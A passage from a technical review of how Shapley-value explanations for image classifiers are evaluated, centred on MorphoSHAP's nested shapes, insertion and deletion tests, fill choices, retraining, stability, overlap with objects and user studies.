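MorphoSHAP, the method from the comparison of six fills, uses shapes that can lie inside one another. The evidence for it comes from a September 2026 preprint by its developers, Prabhakaran and colleagues. They scored MorphoSHAP by inserting and deleting its own shapes, so its tests insert and delete different parts of the image than the tests of other methods do.

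The shapes come from a structure called the Tree of Shapes. For a greyscale image, its construction has four steps.

1. Choose a brightness threshold and separate the pixels below it from the rest.
2. Find every connected dark area and every connected bright area.
3. Fill any holes in each area to make a solid shape.
4. Repeat for the other thresholds. Any two shapes are now either separate or nested, so they form a tree with the whole image at the top.

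In a photograph of a white clock face with one black hand on a grey wall, the area brighter than a threshold between grey and white is the face, with a hole where the hand is. Filling the hole gives a solid disc, and the dark hand forms a second shape inside it. The wall reaches the edge of the image, so filling its hole gives the whole image. MorphoSHAP excludes the whole image, which leaves the disc and the hand as the only components.

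A real photograph has many more shapes, because brightness changes gradually at most edges and each threshold gives a slightly different outline. MorphoSHAP sorts the candidates by area and discards any that overlap the accepted shapes by more than 50%. If overlap means the share of the candidate's area that accepted shapes cover, the sort order affects which shapes are kept. Starting with the smallest shape keeps both the hand and the disc, because the hand covers little of the disc, while starting with the largest discards the hand, which lies entirely inside the disc.

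To build a coalition, MorphoSHAP paints each pixel according to three rules:

- A pixel in at least one kept shape has its original colour.
- A pixel that belongs only to hidden shapes becomes mid-grey.
- A pixel outside every shape always has its original colour.

KernelSHAP then estimates the Shapley values from up to 1,024 coalitions. These are ordinary Shapley values, not Owen values, because the tree supplies the components but doesn't restrict the order in which they enter a coalition.

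### Two consequences of the painting rules

In MorphoSHAP, keeping the clock's disc also keeps the hand, because the hand's pixels belong to both shapes. Adding the hand afterwards changes nothing. Suppose the intact photograph scores 0.90 for "wall clock", and the score is 0.10 when the disc is grey, whether or not the hand is visible. The disc then gets a Shapley value of 0.80 and the hand gets zero. These values would be the same even if the classifier mistook a face without a hand for a plate, because no coalition shows the face without its hand.

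A shape inside k larger accepted shapes can change the score only if it enters before all of them, which happens in one of every k + 1 orders. A low value may therefore mean that the shape is unimportant or that it usually enters too late to have an effect. To distinguish these cases, the analyst can hide only the inner shape. Partition SHAP and ShapBPT don't have this problem because the regions at each split don't overlap.

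The other consequence is that no component receives credit for the wall, because MorphoSHAP never hides it. The empty coalition is a grey disc on the original wall, and the Shapley values add up to the intact image's score minus the score of that picture. If a plain grey image scores 0.10 and the grey disc on the wall scores 0.40, the shapes' values add up to 0.30 less than they would with the plain grey image as the reference.

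MorphoSHAP can't assign any of the score to the area outside its shapes, which limits it as a test for unwanted reliance on the background. In Waterbirds, one of the preprint's datasets, the background tends to match the bird's class. If a classifier relies on water that lies outside every shape, the explanation won't show it. Adding the area outside the shapes as another component, as Any Segment Explanation does, would solve this.

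### Comparing the components

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared shapes with four other types of component on ImageNet. The table gives the published averages for ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. SLIC used 50 superpixels. Otsu's method divides an image into dark and bright areas at one threshold.

| Components | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SLIC superpixels | 0.223 | 0.736 |
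| Otsu areas | 0.406 | 0.553 |
| Tree of rectangles | 0.280 | 0.847 |
| Content-based tree (ShapBPT) | 0.175 | 0.792 |
| MorphoSHAP shapes | 0.126 | 0.876 |

MorphoSHAP had the best ImageNet scores, but ShapBPT had a lower deletion score on images of galaxies (0.074 compared with 0.116) and a higher insertion score on Waterbirds (0.907 compared with 0.889).

The published averages also make the rectangles look better on insertion than the results for the three networks do.

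| Network | Rectangles, deletion | Content-based tree, deletion | Rectangles, insertion | Content-based tree, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.869 | 0.802 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.244 | 0.215 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.741 | 0.733 |
| Plain mean | 0.241 | 0.176 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Published average | 0.280 | 0.175 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

The content-based tree had better deletion scores on all three networks, but better insertion scores only on the transformer. Its insertion score is slightly higher than the rectangles' with plain means, but well behind in the published averages. The ResNet-50 result matches the pattern Rashid and colleagues found on that network. Together, the two papers give reasonable support for content-based regions on deletion, but the better tree for insertion seems to depend on the network.

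The comparison with MorphoSHAP is harder to interpret because its test inserts or deletes one shape at a time. In the clock example, inserting the disc and then the hand gives an insertion score of 0.70, and deleting them in the same order gives a deletion score of 0.30. Suppose the filter also accepts eight numerals inside the disc, which have no effect on the score when the disc is grey and all get a value of zero. With the same classifier, photograph and value for the disc, the insertion score rises to 0.86 and the deletion score falls to 0.14, only because the tests include eight more steps after the one that matters.

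Component size could also contribute, as in the earlier example of a large dog among ten components. With both methods limited to 1,024 coalitions, MorphoSHAP took 0.13 seconds per photograph and SLIC took 0.82 seconds. MorphoSHAP may have been faster because many photographs had fewer than ten shapes, and therefore fewer than 1,024 possible coalitions. With so few shapes, some may have been large.

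A fairer test would count pixels and use the same fill for every method. MorphoSHAP's map can already rank pixels, because it gives each pixel the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it. Until someone runs this test, the table only weakly supports the claim that shapes identify the classifier's evidence better than superpixels or trees do.

### Changing the overlap limit and the size bins

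Prabhakaran and colleagues tested different filter settings on the 200 images from the comparison of fills and again scored MorphoSHAP with its own shapes. The running times include the insertion and deletion tests.

| Overlap limit | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.854 | 0.249 | 1.68 |
| 30% | 0.863 | 0.254 | 2.33 |
| 50% (default) | 0.875 | 0.244 | 3.09 |
| 70% | 0.889 | 0.224 | 5.01 |
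| 90% | 0.902 | 0.213 | 7.59 |

A limit above the default accepts more shapes and improves both scores, but it takes longer, so the default is a compromise between scores and computing time. The additional shapes may capture useful detail, but they may also be near-copies of accepted shapes, which would improve the scores in the same way as the clock's numerals.

The size bins had a much larger effect. By default, MorphoSHAP sorts shapes into eight size ranges, from less than 1% of the image to more than half of it.

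| Size bins | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, evenly spaced | 0.737 | 0.455 | 1.02 |
| 10, evenly spaced | 0.828 | 0.308 | 1.20 |
| 15, evenly spaced | 0.853 | 0.275 | 1.58 |
| 8, default | 0.875 | 0.244 | 3.09 |
| 8, logarithmic | 0.898 | 0.194 | 7.67 |

The spacing of the bins matters as well as their number. The eight default bins did better than 15 evenly spaced ones, probably because the default bins are narrower for small shapes. Changing only the bins moved the insertion score by up to 0.161, more than the 0.140 gap between MorphoSHAP and SLIC in the main comparison.

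The preprint describes the bins inconsistently. In one place they only label shapes after extraction, but in another their boundaries determine which shapes the method extracts. Labels alone could not change the insertion and deletion scores, so the results in the table support the second description. A reproduction should therefore treat the bins as part of the choice of components.

MorphoSHAP also names each shape, for example "small circle" or "large elongated structure". Superpixels from different photographs have no such common names, so the names could help analysts find patterns across a whole class. They are not yet reliable enough to use without checking. In a test on 493 traffic signs with known shapes, the trained naming model correctly named the shapes of 74.4%, compared with 57.0% for fixed geometric rules. Some class-level results also conflict. Prabhakaran and colleagues write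 that rectangles were the leading evidence for 46.2% of street signs, but their table gives 10%.

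## Tests of explanation quality and studies with people

A researcher who calls one explanation better than another may have any of four goals in mind.

| Goal | Question | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the model | Do the values match what changes the classifier's score? | Insertion and deletion scores |
| Stability | Does the map stay similar after a small change to the image or a new random sample? | Repeated explanations |
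| Overlap with the object | Do the highlighted pixels lie on the object? | Comparison with a hand-drawn outline |
| Usefulness to a person | Does the map help someone do a task? | Study with participants |

An explanation that meets one goal may fail another. A map that highlights the centre of every photograph is perfectly stable and often overlaps with the object, but it contains no information about the classifier. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) analysed ten measures of explanation quality for satellite and aerial images. Their categories include faithfulness, robustness and localization, which correspond to fidelity, stability and overlap, but none covers usefulness to a person.

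### How the fill can reverse a ranking

Insertion and deletion scores are the usual evidence for fidelity, but both tests need something to put in place of the hidden pixels. Suppose a photograph of a zebra has two components of equal area, the head and the striped flank. Blur erases the fine stripes but leaves the coarse shape of the head visible, while grey hides the contents of both. The classifier gives these invented scores for "zebra":

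| Components kept | none | Head | Flank | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey fill | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Blurred fill | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Explanation X ranks the head first, and explanation Y ranks the flank first.

| Fill used in the test | Deletion, X | Deletion, Y | Insertion, X | Insertion, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| Blur | 0.675 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.675 |

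X does better on both tests with a grey fill, and Y does better on both with blur. The exact Shapley values are 0.50 for the head and 0.30 for the flank with grey, but 0.15 and 0.55 with blur. Each explanation therefore does better on the tests that use the fill for which its ranking is correct.

The same reversal occurs with a real classifier. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) calculated Shapley values for a ResNet-50 with different fills, then tested each set of values with every fill. Each set's score was in effect its insertion score minus its deletion score. Shapley values calculated with the average ImageNet colour scored 0.044 higher than those calculated with a simple inpainting algorithm when the test used that colour, but 0.070 lower when the test used inpainting. In all four tests, the Shapley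 values calculated with the test's fill had the highest score or were within 0.002 of it.

An analyst can't use these scores to choose a fill, because the test favours explanations that use the same fill as the test. Testing every explanation with several fills, including some that none of the explanations used, would at least show this advantage.

### Step size and units

The number of components moved at each step also affects the score. In the earlier dog example, removing the head, then the body, then the background gives a deletion score of 0.30, and removing the body before the head gives 0.40. If the tester removes the head and body in a single step, both rankings score 0.37. Larger steps require fewer model runs, but the score then doesn't reflect the order of components within a step.

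The result also depends on how many pixels the test removes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, compares three explanation methods on two convolutional networks, filling removed pixels by inpainting. Integrated Gradients reduced the score fastest at first, but its curve then levelled off. A test that stopped early would therefore favour it more than one that removed every pixel.

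Removing scattered pixels, unlike removing a region, breaks up the texture of the whole image, which can confuse a classifier even if none of those pixels mattered much. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the fall in the classifier's score partly to lost information and partly to this disruption. Prabhakaran and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet fit this account, because deleting scattered pixels disrupted recognition but inserting a few on a plain canvas didn't restore it. Of eleven methods, Integrated Gradients, which ranks single pixels, had the second-best deletion score (0.142) but the worst insertion score (0.397).

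The effect of dividing an image into more superpixels can depend on how the hidden ones are coloured. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels. Painting each superpixel with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than painting them all one colour, and the gap grew with the number of superpixels. Small superpixels have nearly uniform colours, so replacing each with its average leaves a recognisable, slightly simplified photograph.

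A score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of a random order and the best order. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends both comparisons and suggests finding the best order by brute-force search. For the dog, the six possible orders have an average deletion score of 0.46 and a best score of 0.30, so an explanation that scores 0.40 is better than chance but much worse than the best order.

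### Forty versions of one test

Blücher and colleagues measured how much such choices affect published rankings. Using 100 ImageNet photographs, they created 40 versions of the test by combining five fills, four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50. With each version of the test, they ranked six explanation methods based on gradients or backward passes through the network, plus a random order.

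Removing the most important superpixels first, as in the deletion test, produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. A researcher who wanted to promote a method could pick a version of the test that favoured it.

To find out why, they removed superpixels in random order and measured the area under the resulting curve. A large area means the classifier still recognises the original class when parts of the image are hidden. The choice of fill affected this area most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels.

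These choices also interacted. Flat colours worked better with a few large superpixels, while inpainting worked better with many small ones, probably because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. Outlines from Segment Anything increased the area for simple fills because the silhouette still revealed the object. Training also affected the results. The two networks had the same architecture, but the one trained with more elaborate image alterations stayed confident even when flat patches covered much of the photograph.

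The area under the curve for a random order limits how much an explanation can improve on chance. If that area is 0.20, a deletion score can be at most 0.20 better than random, because it can't fall below zero, while an insertion score can be up to 0.80 better. Deletion therefore separates explanations well when the fill leaves the image recognisable, and insertion when the fill disrupts it. Across the 40 versions, the spread between methods correlated with the random area at 0.88 when the most important superpixels were removed first, and at −0.92 when the least important were.

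Blücher and colleagues recommend combining the results of removing the most important components first and removing the least important first. With the same fill, removing the least important first is the insertion test run backwards. For example, removing the three least important of ten components leaves the seven most important visible, the same image that the insertion test shows after seven steps. The combined measure is therefore the insertion score minus the deletion score. A random order scores zero on this measure on average, whatever the fill.

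This difference produced seven distinct rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for the separate measures, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. Its value also varied less across the 40 versions. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network, its variance was 0.0005, against 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two measures separately.

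The improvement is real, but it doesn't settle which fill to use for Shapley values. The reversal between the average colour and inpainting occurred on this combined measure. It didn't appear in the 40 versions because none of the ranked methods hides superpixels to calculate its values, so none could benefit from a matching fill.

The combined measure is more convincing for comparing Shapley values with other kinds of explanation. In a test with 25 superpixels and an inpainting fill, Shapley values calculated with inpainting scored 0.47 and those calculated with the average colour scored 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.23. The inpainting Shapley values benefit from using the same fill as the test, but even the average-colour ones, which lack that advantage, scored higher than every method that doesn't use Shapley values.

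### Retraining the classifier

Another way to handle unnatural images is to train a classifier on them. In a retraining test, researchers hide the most important pixels in every training and test image, train a new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the hidden pixels contained information that the rest of the image could not replace. Blücher and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues for this approach and note that it requires a lot of computation. For example, testing eight methods at five levels of removal would require training 40 networks.

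The shape of the hidden area can make a correct explanation score badly. Suppose an explanation of handwritten digits correctly marks the pen strokes. Painting them grey leaves a vertical grey line for a 1 and a grey ring for a 0, so the new classifier can still identify the digit from the grey shape. Its accuracy stays high, which makes the marked strokes appear unimportant.

Rong and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tried to remove this clue with a fill they call noisy linear imputation, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. They trained another network to tell replaced pixels from original ones, which was much harder with their fill than with a fixed value. They then compared eight explanation methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With the new fill, different versions of the test agreed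 more closely, and the results with and without retraining were similar enough that they consider retraining unnecessary. Results on Food-101, a collection of food photographs, supported this conclusion.

Skipping the retraining also avoids underrating parts that the original classifier depends on. If a classifier recognises a cat by its left ear, hiding that ear may change the classifier's score a lot. But a new classifier trained without left ears can learn to use the right one and be just as accurate, so the retraining test would count the left ear as unimportant. Retraining measures what information the data contain, so it is weak evidence about which parts a particular network uses.

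*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests explanations on computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed individually. Researchers can generate the same bird without its beak, for example, and compare the change in the classifier's output with the value that an explanation gives the beak. This is a cleaner test than masking the beak, which would leave a grey patch or blurred area in the image. The result still depends on comparing the beak with one particular alternative, a bird with no beak, and a method that does well on simple artificial birds may do worse on photographs.

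### Stability under noise

Hryniewska and colleagues tested whether outlining an object by hand makes an explanation more stable. They added increasingly strong noise to ten MNIST images and measured how much the LIME maps changed. They compared a version in which the algorithm chose all the superpixels with LIMEcraft, in which a person had first outlined the digit. Both versions used the same clustering algorithm.

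With little or no noise, the two versions gave similar maps. With strong noise, the LIMEcraft maps changed less, because the outline of the digit stayed fixed while the automatic superpixels moved. This is reasonable evidence that unstable components can cause unstable explanations, though the test was narrow, covering only ten digits and one small network.

A stable map isn't necessarily faithful. Noise may change what the classifier relies on, and a faithful map should then change too. When testing stability, researchers should therefore record how much the classifier's score changed, to distinguish an unstable explanation from an unstable classifier.

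### Why overlap with the object can mislead

As in the earlier example of boats and water, a map that highlights only the object can miss evidence that the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. With a fixed fill, it gives these invented scores for "cow":

| Components kept | none | Cow | Grass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

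The Shapley values are 0.25 for the cow and 0.55 for the grass. A map that assigns the whole 0.80 to the cow overlaps perfectly with the animal but wrongly credits it with the grass's 0.55. Someone who trusted this map would expect the classifier to recognise a cow on a beach, where it may well fail. The accurate map would score worse on overlap because it assigns most of the 0.80 to the grass.

In an example from Hryniewska and colleagues, a skin-lesion classifier gave a photograph a 54.79% probability of showing melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles). When they removed the hair and filled the gaps by inpainting, the probability fell to 33.54%, and melanoma became the most likely class. A map confined to the lesion would not have shown the hair's effect. The inpainting could also have changed the skin's appearance, so repeating the edit with another fill would give firmer evidence of that effect.

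Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, measured how well explanations overlapped hand-marked areas of images. They tested 11 networks and five explanation methods, including GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values for single pixels. For each image, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the marked area contained and calculated the share that fell inside it. The marked area's share of the image is a useful comparison because a random map would score about the same.

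| Images | Marked area | GradientSHAP overlap | Classifier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 18.1% | 19.8% to 23.3% | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 32.5% to 35.6% | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| X-rays of collapsed lungs | 1.4% | 1.6% to 3.1% | 0.77 to 0.87 |

The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the classifiers were very accurate on the first two datasets, but the GradientSHAP maps overlapped with the marked areas only slightly more than random maps would. Larger networks didn't consistently do better.

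Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the classifiers may use cues outside the marked areas. That is possible, but gradients for single pixels are often noisy, and a poor explanation of a classifier that did use the marked area could produce the same numbers. Hiding the marked area and measuring the change in the classifier's score would help distinguish these two possibilities. Overlap can still be a good test of an explanation when researchers have independently confirmed that the classifier uses the marked area.

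### People guessing the class from a masked image

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP's nested shapes with people and automated scores. They used 150 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and added simple names such as "dog" or "monkey" to the technical labels. Each participant worked through 20 photographs in two tasks.

1. Look at one method's heat map and a masked image that shows only the area it ranks highest. Choose the object from four classes or answer "not sure".
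2. Look at the original photograph, its correct label and the maps from all four methods. Choose the one or two that give the clearest and most accurate explanation.

| Method | Correct guesses | Chosen as clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Partition SHAP | 81.6% | Not reported |

In this study, people made the most correct guesses with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network, but they reported liking it least.

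An analysis of variance found a significant effect of the method on accuracy (F = 4.4, p < 0.01). This shows only that the four methods were not all equally accurate, which is weaker than Prabhakaran and colleagues' conclusion that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class. With 976 trials split evenly, each method had about 244 answers, so MorphoSHAP's lead over ShapBPT comes to ten answers and Grad-CAM's lead over MorphoSHAP to five. The standard error of each difference is about three percentage points, so only the differences from Partition SHAP are reasonably convincing. Even those are less certain than they look, because the reported F can be reproduced by treating all 976 answers as independent, and answers from the same person are probably related.

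MorphoSHAP also had the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds, which the paper describes as the lowest cognitive load. The differences in time were not significant (F = 0.4), so they don't support that claim.

The paper gives the number of participants as 43 in most places and 42 in one. Neither number fits the 976 trials, since even 43 people with 20 photographs each would produce only 860. The preference figures are also incomplete. They add up to 99.9%, which leaves almost nothing for Partition SHAP, although participants saw its maps and could choose two maps at a time.

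The researchers showed MorphoSHAP's most important shape. For the other methods, they showed the highest-ranked pixels until they covered the same area, so that no method gained an advantage by revealing more of the photograph. But MorphoSHAP always showed one complete shape, while the limit could cut through a region that ShapBPT or Partition SHAP would have kept whole. Repeating the task at several fixed sizes, such as 5%, 10% and 20% of the image, would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on this rule.

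A more basic limitation is that participants guessed the object, not the classifier's answer. If the classifier recognised cows by the grass, a faithful map would reveal grass, and people would probably guess wrong. A map that revealed the cow would score better on the task even though it explained the classifier less accurately. The preference task has the same problem, because participants knew the correct label but could not check what the classifier had used.

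### Ratings and preferences

Rashid and colleagues also ran a user study for ShapBPT, in which people preferred its maps. In the later study by MorphoSHAP's developers, MorphoSHAP came first by a wide margin and ShapBPT second. Each study favoured its researchers' own method, so a comparison by an independent group would be more persuasive.

The LIMEcraft study asked people for opinions about a tool instead of a choice between finished maps. After a pilot, 20 people used LIME and LIMEcraft to examine an Inception-v3 classifier on five photographs and then filled in a questionnaire. The median time was 38 minutes, and 40% of the participants had not known LIME before. Participants rated LIMEcraft higher than LIME on every question, with the largest differences for the quality of the superpixel boundaries and the ability to change the number of superpixels. Those who knew LIME better rated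 its automatic superpixels lower.

Participants disagreed about whether editing the image made the classifier's weaknesses easier to find and whether they would use LIMEcraft again. The results are good evidence that users want control over the components. They don't show that this control leads to more accurate conclusions, because Hryniewska and colleagues didn't count how many weaknesses people found with each tool. The researchers also warn that users won't outline a region they don't expect to matter.

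High ratings can be misleading for the same reason. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) corrects for the unnatural images that a sliding grey patch creates. Participants, apparently 39 of them, rated the corrected maps much higher for satisfaction, understanding and trust, with the largest effect on trust, at two standard deviations. But trust is only desirable if the map is right, and people could trust a tidy map just as easily if it showed the wrong evidence.

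In a better test of usefulness, people would predict what the classifier will do. Researchers could use a network like the one Nagarajan and colleagues trained, with a red marker on every dog image, and first confirm that it relies on the marker. Some participants would each see maps from one method, then predict the classifier's answers for new photographs with the marker added or removed. Others would make the same predictions without maps. Researchers could check the predictions by running the classifier. A map that highlighted the dog but not the marker would lead people to predict wrongly, even if they found it clear.
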